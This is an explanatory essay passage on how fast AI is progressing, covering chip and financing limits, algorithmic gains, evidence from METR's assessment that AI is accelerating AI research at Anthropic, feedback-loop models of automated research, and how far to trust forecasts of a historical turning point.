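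AI's share of the world's chip production can't keep rising for long either. In 2025 the scarce inputs were advanced packaging, which joins the pieces of a chip together, and high-bandwidth memory, which feeds it data quickly, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The market researcher IDC says that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders now take about half of available memory capacity, and it expects shipments of both phones and PCs to fall by about 14% in 2026 (Android Authority, 2026, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027*). AI has been growing partly at the expense of phones and computers, and once it takes half of the supply, its share can at most double.

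Electricity looks like less of a constraint than Epoch AI expected in 2024, at least for a single site. Epoch AI estimated then that a training run on the fourfold trend would need about 6 gigawatts in 2030. The largest AI data centre in operation in September 2026, Colossus 2, had an estimated 946 megawatts for its computers, according to Epoch AI's ranking. Reaching 6 gigawatts at one site would take growth of about 60% a year for four years, which would be difficult but conceivable. Companies can also spread a training run over several sites.

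AI companies haven't run out of money either. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, and its compute spending is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. In August, Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concluded from Anthropic's plans that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Revenue explains much of the companies' ability to keep spending. Todd puts the leading companies' combined revenue at around $100 billion a year and estimates that it grew at a rate of 5.5-fold a year in the first nine months of 2026, up from threefold in 2024.

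But the spending now depends on that growth continuing. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected in June that five of the biggest builders, including Microsoft and Amazon, would soon invest more cash than their businesses bring in. Anthropic has disclosed about $895 billion in future commitments, according to Fortune. That equals about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. If customers' spending stopped growing, the slowdown could come before the chip factories reached their limits.

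Capacity for running models is growing faster than capacity for training them. Epoch AI estimated in November that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while compute had grown 2.6-fold. Agents depend heavily on memory and on the connections between chips, which have improved faster than calculating speed. Epoch AI expects growth in agent capacity to slow, but while the current pace lasts, companies can run many more agents even if they can't train much larger models. This would matter a great deal if those agents could do AI research.

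### Repeated claims that AI had hit a wall

The limits on computing power are still mostly ahead, but people have repeatedly said that progress was already over. In late 2024, many thought that making models larger had stopped improving them much. On the day in December when OpenAI announced o3, the Wall Street Journal reported on delays to GPT-5. OpenAI said that o3 could solve 25% of FrontierMath, a set of problems hard enough to challenge professional mathematicians, while its predecessor could solve hardly any. The improvement came from reinforcement learning, which the pessimists had not taken into account.

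Agents were the next disappointment. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called them "slop" and said they would take another decade to work. Two months later, after trying newer ones, he wrote that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer".

Brookings repeated the claim in February 2026, arguing that scaling was producing only modest gains on selected benchmarks, that models had become hard to tell apart in practice, and that future progress would come from useful applications. This reasonably described how the products felt to many users, but it failed as a forecast within weeks. Anthropic's Mythos Preview appeared in April and was well ahead of the trend on a combination of benchmarks. According to 80,000 Hours, the leading explanation is that Anthropic had given it a much larger pretraining run, which is the kind of scaling Brookings had found unpromising.

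Scores on reasoning tests rose even faster. When the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) released *ARC-AGI-3* in March, people could solve all of its unfamiliar environments, and frontier models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes. On the standard setup, Astra scored 70.3% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%.

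Mathematics is the clearest case. In August 2025 Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but models had nearly solved the test by September 2026. They then solved problems that no human had. In October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as OpenAI (2026) announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. They also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption behind many proofs that particular computing problems are hard, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow (2026) describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

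Todd was more optimistic about AI than most people, and his FrontierMath forecast was still at least three years too late. Anyone who now says that models have stopped improving should explain why they are right when earlier pessimists were wrong. But those pessimists predicted that progress would stall while compute was still growing quickly. Todd's argument is about what happens once growth in compute slows, so the record of 2026 can't test it.

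### Why the records don't settle the question

Recent progress was fast partly because companies shifted training compute to reinforcement learning, which they can do only once. In 2024 reinforcement learning used a tiny fraction of training compute, so companies could expand it far faster than their total supply of chips. It now uses more than half, and from here on it can grow only about as fast as training compute as a whole. Extending the 2025 and 2026 trend in a straight line therefore assumes that researchers will find another method with as much room to grow. Todd points out that they have found one every year or two so far, but that is a short record to rely on.

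The most impressive results can also be very expensive. OpenAI's models wrote more than 100 billion tokens, or word fragments, in solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. Todd equates that to over 1,000 years of human thinking. He also estimates that a company can get abilities about two years early by paying 100,000 times as much to let a model think for longer. A record can therefore show what AI will do cheaply in 2028 rather than what most firms can afford today. If chips become scarce, companies will have to divide them between these long computations, training and serving paying customers.

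Tests also tend to use tasks that a computer can grade. On METR's coding, cybersecurity and AI research tasks, frontier models in September 2026 completed half of those that take a skilled person more than 16 hours. At an 80% success rate, they could complete only tasks that take that person about three hours. Most jobs consist of longer projects with vaguer goals, and nobody knows how much compute models would need to do those well.

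Epoch AI tried to test something closer to real employment by giving six models tasks from its own office. Its *Our latest work* reported in November that none met the standard it expects of an employee, even though the six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two strongest on its index of benchmark results. One small research group's tasks can't represent the whole economy, and the models may have fallen only slightly short. Still, models from the same month could score 100% on a reasoning test and fail to do a researcher's job, so a perfect score isn't evidence that AI has crossed the threshold in Todd's argument.

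### Whether better algorithms could make up the difference

The most serious objection is that researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute, and they might continue to do so when growth in the chip supply slows. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates of how long it takes to halve the compute needed for a given level of performance: six months, seven and a half months and eight months. These correspond to gains of roughly three- to fourfold a year, about as much as companies have been getting from additional compute.

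Continued algorithmic gains would change the worked example a lot. If compute growth fell to 1.5-fold a year and algorithms kept improving threefold, effective compute would still grow 4.5-fold a year, down from about twelvefold now. The yearly chance of crossing the threshold would then fall by a factor of about 1.7 instead of 3.4. The years before 2030 would still be the most likely time for a crossing, but years in the 2030s would not be much less likely.

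Algorithmic progress might not keep up that pace, though. Researchers find improvements by running experiments, which need compute. Epoch AI expects slower growth in compute to mean fewer or smaller experiments, and so fewer discoveries. Each discovery also tends to make the next one harder, which is why Todd thinks steady progress requires a growing workforce. If algorithmic progress slowed in the same proportion as compute growth, the full factor of 3.4 would apply again. All three estimates come from years when compute was growing very quickly, so we can't use them to determine how much of the progress would continue without that growth.

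The size of the gains is also less settled than the three estimates suggest. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* argues for a rate of about sixtyfold. It leaves out proprietary models whose training compute is unknown, and a few unusual models strongly influence some of its results. It also measures catching up, which means reaching an existing level of performance with less compute. Copying last year's best model with less compute doesn't necessarily make next year's easier to build. The disagreement between threefold and sixtyfold is far larger than any disagreement about chips, which supports Epoch AI's description of algorithmic progress as *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

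The 2030s will matter much less than the next few years only if algorithmic progress slows along with growth in compute. That is plausible while people do most of the research, because the supply of good researchers grows slowly and they need chips to test their ideas. It is much less certain if AI takes over the research, because a laboratory could then add researchers by running more copies of a model, although the copies would also need chips for their experiments.

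## Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

A laboratory whose models do its research could keep improving them even when it can't buy more chips. Better software lets the same chips run more copies of a model, or a more capable model, which can then look for further improvements. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find.

### When the loop gathers speed

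Suppose that AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. Let *A* be the efficiency of the software, meaning how much AI work each chip can do, and let *E* be all the research effort so far. Twice the efficiency gives the laboratory twice as much AI labour, so effort accumulates in proportion to *A*. Let *r* be the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative effort doubles. Then:

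*A ∝ E^r, and E grows at a rate proportional to A*

Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before, because researchers find the easy improvements first. But each doubling also doubles the rate of research effort, so the time per doubling changes by a factor of 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1). If r is 1, the two effects cancel and progress is steady. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if r is below 1.

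| r | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings, if the first takes three months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 19 months |
| 1 | the same | 30 months |
| 0.8 | 1.19 times | 74 months |

Ten doublings would make the software about a thousand times as efficient. The three-month figure is an illustrative assumption. At r = 1.2, the model implies infinitely many doublings within about 28 months. That is impossible, so r would have to fall at some point as the software approached its limits. Even at r = 0.8, the loop would produce a thousandfold improvement in about six years without more chips.

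### Experiments need chips too

In principle, one can estimate r from history by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown, but it is hard to decide what counts as effort.

Figures that 80,000 Hours uses give a rough estimate of r. Better algorithms make computing power about three times as effective each year. OpenAI's workforce grew tenfold in about four years, or 1.8-fold a year. If research effort across the field grew at that rate, r was about 1.9, and the loop would accelerate sharply.

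But researchers also had far more chips to test their ideas on. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that includes both:

*software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45*

If compute for experiments grew fourfold a year, total effort grew about 2.6-fold, and each doubling of effort produced only 1.17 doublings of efficiency. In a loop with fixed chips, only the labour grows, so multiplying that figure by 0.55 gives an r of about 0.64, and the loop gradually dies out. One company's headcount represents a whole field poorly, so neither number is very reliable. Still, the same history supports opposite conclusions depending on how much experiments matter.

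The main objection to expecting an intelligence explosion is that research also needs chips, and some steps can't be hurried, such as waiting for a training run to finish. A laboratory that suddenly had ten times as many researchers but no more chips would have a long queue for the chips. If a fifth of a research project's time is spent on this kind of waiting, AI that does everything else ten times faster speeds up the whole project only 3.6 times, and no AI could speed it up more than five times.

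AI could ease the shortage by choosing experiments better. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this on eight unpublished problems like those that frontier laboratories work on. A model proposes an experiment, a separate coding agent runs it and reports the result, and the model decides what to try next. The model must stop after 40 hours of computing on an H100 chip or 120 hours of elapsed time. The coding agent is always the same, so a model can't do well just by being a better programmer. Twenty-four human experts also took part, at least two on each problem, and Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models with the best human attempt.

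The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed 2.3 times less experimental compute than the experts to reach the same score, at about a thirtieth of the cost. The estimate is uncertain because it is based on only eight problems (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The models' advantage in compute efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

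That acceleration disappears when Jaffe and Sherburn measure the models by their final scores, which have kept doubling about every 14.6 months. The two measures can differ because extra compute often raises scores very little near the top of a scale. If an expert would need twice the compute to score slightly higher, a model that scores slightly higher counts as twice as efficient. So the three-month figure may exaggerate how fast the models' judgement is improving. The experiments that decide how a laboratory trains its next frontier model are also much larger than 40 hours on one chip, and the 2.3-fold saving may not carry over to them. If it did, it would help the laboratory's research as much as having 2.3 times as many chips for experiments.

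### From a day's work to a month's

To run research by itself, an AI would also have to manage long projects. METR tracks progress towards this with time horizons, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how it measures them. Skilled professionals first attempt more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR averages the times of those who succeed at each task. A model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve showing how the model's success rate changes with the time the tasks take people. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate.

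A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on two-hour tasks overall, but it can be much more reliable on some than on others. GPT-5, whose horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. That partly answers Narayanan's complaint about agent benchmarks, since a firm could safely hand over the first group if it knew in advance which tasks those were.

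METR (2026) revised the series in January. Its original data showed the horizon doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. For models released since 2024, it has doubled every three to four months, which *METR Time Horizons* describes as a tenfold increase a year. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the series with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially.

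The difference between the two rates is easy to underestimate. A working month is about 167 hours, so going from 8-hour tasks to month-long ones takes log₂(167 ÷ 8), or about 4.4 doublings. The table also shows how long it would take to reach month-long tasks starting from METR's figures for September 2026.

| Starting horizon | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 31 months | 15 months |
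| 16 hours (50% success, September 2026) | 24 months | 12 months |
| 3 hours (80% success, September 2026) | 41 months | 20 months |

On the faster trend, models would complete half of month-long tasks by about September 2027 and 80% by about May 2028. On the slower trend, they would not reach 80% until early 2030.

The starting points for these projections are uncertain. METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had before November. As of January, it had timed people on only five of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human times and found that the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, though the doubling times changed by less than 10%. An error of 2.3 would shift the projected dates by about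 four months on the faster trend and eight months on the slower one, so the choice of trend matters more. METR may also have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, a bias that ErnestScribbler couldn't test and that might change the trend itself.

The fall in doubling time from seven months to three or four is weak evidence that AI is speeding up its own development, because it began in 2024, when models could do little AI research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability and attributes it to reasoning models, which people designed. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that the pace would drop in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took a sizable share of computing power. Reinforcement learning now takes more than half of training compute, and the pace hasn't clearly dropped. Something else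 may be keeping it up, and AI's own contribution is an obvious candidate.

### Inside Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff looked directly for AI's contribution to research at Anthropic by examining internal records on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, and by interviewing about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

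The public part of the evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models lowers the figure to 1.4. Anthropic's older models may have scored below their true ability, which would exaggerate the improvement since, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

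Some of the apparent acceleration could also be a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, probably caused by its larger pretraining run. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that Anthropic's public models alone are consistent with one jump and no lasting change of pace, but the unreleased models that METR included are not. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the graph with both a jump at Mythos and a steeper line afterwards, which fits the points quite well. The later line is 1.63 times as steep as the earlier one, so this version still shows a lasting acceleration, though a smaller one than without the jump.

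METR's staff guess that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. They are confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it, though they think causes other than AI mattered in late 2025. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that, if the 80% figure is right, AI alone would be making progress about 1.7 times as fast.

Outsiders cannot check the most important step, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the evidence could help other developers move faster. The redactions cover METR's analysis of bottlenecks and its reasons for thinking that AI is the main cause. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it.

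### How much faster the researchers would have to be

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains why AI must have made researchers much more than twice as fast if it has doubled the pace of progress. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

Progress comes from more compute and from better algorithms, and AI researchers can speed up only the second. 80,000 Hours' figures put the earlier growth in effective compute at twelvefold a year, with compute contributing fourfold and algorithms threefold. Doubling that pace would mean 144-fold growth a year. If compute still contributed fourfold, algorithms would have to contribute 36-fold, which means improving about 3.3 times as fast. Cotra's own estimate is two to three times.

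Better algorithms in turn require both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and experiments don't speed up, the gain in labour has to be the square of the gain in algorithms, or about four- to ninefold for a two- to threefold gain in algorithms. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the gain in labour has to keep growing to sustain the new pace. Cotra estimates that the gain needed is about tenfold, as if each researcher had ten days for every calendar day, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold.

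Other evidence suggests a smaller number. In a July note, METR (2026) considered the effect of Anthropic's researchers producing eight times as much code. If they used to spend half their time coding, their research would go about 2.8 times as fast, or less if the new code is needlessly long or barely useful. Under Cotra's assumptions, 2.8 times the labour would make algorithms improve about 1.7 times as fast and overall progress go 1.3 times as fast. That is at the bottom of the range METR considers plausible. October's models were better than July's, but it would take a large improvement to go from threefold to tenfold in one summer.

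Researchers' impressions can't settle which is right. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for relying on a small staff survey and for counting one missing answer as a "no". A survey by METR (2026) separates speed from value because people who have AI also do extra tasks they once wouldn't have thought worth the trouble, so the amount of work they finish rises more than its value.

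Controlled experiments would be better, but they have become hard to run. METR (2026) had open-source programmers do some tasks with AI and others without. With the tools of early 2025, tasks took 19% longer when programmers used AI. In a follow-up with later tools, tasks done with AI took 18% less time for returning programmers and 4% less for new recruits, but both results are consistent with no effect. METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because the experiment missed some of the people and tasks that AI helped most. Neither experiment tested the models Anthropic uses today.

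### Whether compute is already holding research back

Davidson (2026), a researcher at Forethought, considers in *Updates from METR report* what the assessment implies about the loop. He splits it into three links: more capable models provide more research labour, more labour leads to more effective research, and more research makes the models more capable. He now thinks the first link is much stronger than he had believed and the third a little stronger. The chip shortage would limit the second. He argues that extra labour can't be nearly useless without extra chips, because progress has already roughly doubled while growth in compute stayed the same. Compute could still become a bottleneck later, especially if the best new algorithms only work in larger training runs. He concludes that the evidence for an accelerating loop isn't overwhelming and that it "still could go either way", meaning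 that r could be above or below 1.

Tadepalli disputes the premise about compute. A company whose researchers had become more productive would have a strong incentive to give them more chips for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, which is separate from experiment compute. If labour and experiment compute grew by the same factor, Greenblatt's formula would give labour 55% of the credit, which would reduce METR's 80% to 44%. Tadepalli also puts AI's share of the acceleration below half and says this doesn't depend on the exact formula.

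If Tadepalli is right, Davidson's argument against the strong form of the chip objection is much weaker, because the laboratory had more chips when it sped up. The argument from incentives doesn't show how many chips Anthropic actually moved, though the company must know. METR's finding of no obvious bottleneck over the next year supports Davidson, and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, considers it significant, but the analysis behind it is redacted. The finding also covers a year in which Anthropic expects to keep buying chips, so it is only indirect evidence about a loop that has to run without new ones.

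### Anthropic's threshold

According to Cotra's summary, Anthropic's safety policy sets its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. The company meets it if it observes *or expects* progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and if AI could plausibly be the reason.

Anthropic's public risk report of August put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but Anthropic also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from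 the models of mid-July was low but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

At the start of November, Anthropic said in its filing to sell shares that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, and said it was not relying on what it had observed from current models.

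Cotra thinks METR's findings show that Anthropic's observed speedup had already crossed the threshold. The two positions are closer than they sound. METR compared the past year with an average over 19 months, while the policy's baseline is the fastest sustained rate before AI helped much. A faster baseline gives a smaller multiple. With an estimate of 1.9 and an interval that starts at 1.5, reasonable people can disagree about whether anyone has observed a factor of two. On the question of the feedback loop, Anthropic's statement adds a forecast by people who can see the hidden evidence, but no new measurement.

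### Research that nobody can grade automatically

Nearly all of these measurements use tasks with a clear goal and an answer that a computer can check. METR designs its tasks so that someone new to the project could do them. A two-hour task is one that takes a new hire or a contractor two hours, and a colleague who knew the project might do it much faster. The tasks also involve no other people and no disagreement about the goal. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic checks.

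Data from inside the companies suggest that the difference is very large. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated METR horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google have published on their own staff's research tasks. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if it stayed constant, real work would lag about 18 months behind the benchmark on the faster trend, or three years on the slower one. Naam finds that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted.

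Models seem particularly weak at choosing what to work on. METR asked models to design new tests of AI for its November update, and its staff considered none of them useful. Newsroom America reports that models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *TasteVal* doesn't cover how well models choose problems, because it gives them the problem to work on.

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the scientific literature up to 2025, collected more than 90,000 research proposals from them, and compared these with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The proposals matched the broad directions of the published work but matched its concrete approaches far less well. The method is flawed because it would give a low score to a brilliant idea that no human had in 2026.

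A test at Anthropic avoids that problem by using experts' preferences. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had experienced researchers compare 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and estimated that another human researcher would agree with the verdicts 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This fits the worry that AI will help less with safety research than with making models more capable, though the test included no capabilities research for comparison.

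AI's weak judgement need not stop the loop. People can choose the research directions while AI does the rest, and a laboratory with cheap AI labour can try many mediocre ideas to find a good one. But testing many ideas takes a lot of compute, so weak judgement makes the compute bottleneck worse.

### How to tell whether the loop sustains itself

A twofold speed-up could occur whether r is above or below 1. While AI is taking over a growing share of the research, progress accelerates even if r is 0.8, because each new model replaces more human work. Whether r is above 1 becomes apparent once AI does nearly all the research and little human work is left to replace.

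The decisive result would then be a series of software improvements, each arriving sooner than the last, at a laboratory that had stopped adding compute for training and experiments. A single comparison would not be enough, because at r = 1.2 each doubling takes only 11% less time than the one before, and the uncertainty in METR's estimate is many times larger than that. The sixth doubling, however, would take 56% as long as the first at r = 1.2 and 2.4 times as long at r = 0.8. If the first doubling took three months, the first five would take about 12 months in total at r = 1.2 and 22 months at r = 0.8.

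No leading laboratory is likely to stop adding chips for a year to run this test. A company could approximate it by publishing how much compute its researchers use for experiments, separately from training and serving customers, so that outsiders could subtract the effect of added compute. The same figure would do much to resolve the dispute between Davidson and Tadepalli. The waiting period Amodei wants to make law would also help measure AI's share of the acceleration. If researchers had to work with an older model and their progress barely slowed, AI was contributing less than METR thinks.

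AI might already have advanced a good deal by the time such a test had a clear result. Davidson expects that fully automating AI research would make progress two to three times as fast, even if the feedback loop never accelerated it further. At that pace, ten years of progress at the earlier rate would take three to five years.

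## How far to trust forecasts of a turning point

Any date given for the automation of AI research is a forecast, and people have long been too ready to believe that they live at a decisive moment. In the third century BC, the statesman Li Si urged the king of Qin to attack the other Chinese states at once because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". He had a point, since Qin unified China in 221 BC and emperors ruled it for most of the next two thousand years, although Qin's own dynasty collapsed after about 15 years. But Li Si would probably have been just as certain if the war had been about to go badly, so his certainty was poor evidence that he was right.

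### The odds against living at the hinge of history

The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote that "we live during the hinge of history". MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, argues that this is quite unlikely, and cites Li Si to show how easily people overrate the events around them. He calls a time influential if money or effort spent directly on doing good at that time can be expected to achieve a lot, which is close to the condition of leverage. But people can also invest their money and spend it later. At 5% a year, it grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years, so someone who cares about the distant future should spend it now only if today's opportunities are exceptional.

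MacAskill argues that, before looking at any evidence, you should treat yourself as a random draw from everyone who will ever live. In the same way, a random person in Scotland has a 100 in 5.4 million chance of being one of its 100 funniest people. If humanity settles other star systems, a trillion trillion people may be still to come, and your chance of being among the million most influential is one in a million trillion. With only a hundred trillion people to come, it is one in 100 million. To raise that to 10%, you would need evidence about ten million times more likely if you are among the million most influential than if you are not. Statisticians call a factor of 100 decisive, and a clinical trial that just reaches statistical significance provides a factor of about 3.

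He also finds the claim suspicious. If an argument puts you at the most important moment in history, you should wonder whether it is sound, just as you would wonder whether anybody had shuffled a pack of cards that came out with every suit in perfect order.

His other objection is that later generations know more. An educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms, and would have done more good by passing money on to us than by trying to improve the distant future himself. If knowledge keeps growing, we should expect our descendants to be better placed than we are to do that.

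### Reasons to start from better odds

Mogensen points out in *The hinge of history hypothesis* (2022) that much of the improbability comes from how MacAskill words the claim. MacAskill's version assumes that humanity will have an enormous future, whereas Parfit thought our time was critical partly because humanity might not survive it. Suppose humanity has a 10% chance of dying out with the 7.7 billion people now alive. Your chance of being among the million most influential people from now on is then at least 10% of one million in 7.7 billion, or about 1 in 77,000. That is still small, but it is 13 trillion times larger than one in a million trillion.

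Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, objected to spreading the probability evenly over the whole of the future. Some events can happen only once, such as extinction or a takeover that permanently settles who rules. An early one prevents any later one, so early periods should get more of the probability. Ord used the mathematician Laplace's rule that if something hasn't happened in *n* periods, the chance that it happens in the next is about 1 in *n* + 2. Our species has existed for about 2,000 centuries, which gives this century a chance of about 1 in 2,000. But about a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, so if you measure time in lives instead of years, the chance is about 5%.

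MacAskill replied that the same rule would have made the first human 50% confident of being the strongest person ever, and that its answer depends heavily on when you start counting. Ord would apply the rule only where an early event prevents later ones. A critical period for AI partly fits that description. A permanent takeover could happen only once, but governments could face several periods when their decisions about AI matter a great deal.

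MacAskill accepts that the present is clearly unusual. If the world economy grew by even 2% a year for 10,000 years, it would have to produce 10^19 times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy. Fast growth must therefore be brief, and while it lasts, people invent dangerous technologies unusually often. He considers this the strongest argument against his view, but it only shows that some time in the next few thousand years is likely to be very influential, not that this time is the 2020s.

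By 2025 he had largely changed his mind about AI. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he had been informally comparing people who expect the world to carry on as usual with people who reason from underlying mechanisms. The second group, he said, had made better predictions about the coronavirus, solar power and AI. Like Todd, he singled out the next five to ten years because investment in AI can't keep growing this fast. But he wished he had kept a more formal record, and said that superforecasters, people with exceptional records of predicting world events, don't share many of his current views.

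### A worked example

A government deciding on chip exports only has to compare this decade with others in which someone could act instead, not with every decade in the next billion years. MacAskill also considers a narrower claim about the next 1,000 years. If all 100 decades in that period were equally likely to be the most influential, each would have a 1% chance. Over a single century, each decade's chance would be 10%.

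Bayes' rule shows how evidence should change such a starting probability, or prior:

*new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)*

Suppose the evidence about AI is 50 times likelier if this is the decisive decade than if it isn't. A prior of 1% means odds of 1 to 99. Multiplying by 50 gives 50 to 99, and 50 ÷ 149 is about 34%. Other inputs give very different answers:

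| Prior | Evidence 5 times likelier | 50 times likelier | 500 times likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 5% | 33% |
| 1% | 5% | 34% | 83% |
| 10% | 36% | 85% | 98% |

Nobody has measured either input to these forecasts. Two people who agree about every fact concerning AI could in good faith give forecasts of 5% and 85% because one started by assuming the turning point could come at any time in the next 10,000 years and the other in the next 100.

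We can estimate the strength of the evidence by counting past false alarms. *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, the 2019 post in which MacAskill first published his argument, lists periods that must have seemed decisive at the time, including the lives of the great religious founders, the Reformation and the two world wars. He guesses that in at least one century in 100, people would have had seemingly strong evidence that their own time was the most influential. Such evidence can therefore be at most 100 times more likely in a century that is the most influential than in one that isn't.

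AI has had false alarms too. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Suppose leading researchers were similarly overconfident in two of the seven decades before this one. Their confidence today would then be at most 3.5 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, which would raise a 1% prior to only about 3%. But today's forecasters can also cite working products and new mathematical proofs, while Simon had nothing comparable.

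The same evidence is easy to count more than once, because benchmark scores, revenue and warnings from insiders all rise when models improve. If each of the three were four times as likely in a decisive decade as in other decades, and they were independent, together they would raise a 1% prior to 39%, but if they all reflect the same improvement, the probability is closer to 4%.

### Forecasts that were too slow

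In the 18 months to October 2026, AI moved faster than most forecasters expected. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares the forecasts with what happened:

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
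| Share of work tasks that people do with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | about 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd says it would have been reasonable to expect whatever they promised within six months to take six to 18 months.

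Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often picked a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought about test scores in percentage points, even though a rise from 2% to 4% can take as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. But forecasts that extend an old trend will always predict too little progress when it speeds up and too much when it slows down, so it would be a mistake to correct every future forecast by the amount these missed.

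The 2022 tournament that Williams cites had a similar result. In the tournament, 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered questions about threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 answers to come due. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning an olympiad gold medal by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. AI's success doesn't by itself show that 2.3% was a bad estimate, because unlikely things sometimes happen. But the superforecasters also gave only a 7% to 20% chance to the scores that AI reached on three other tests.

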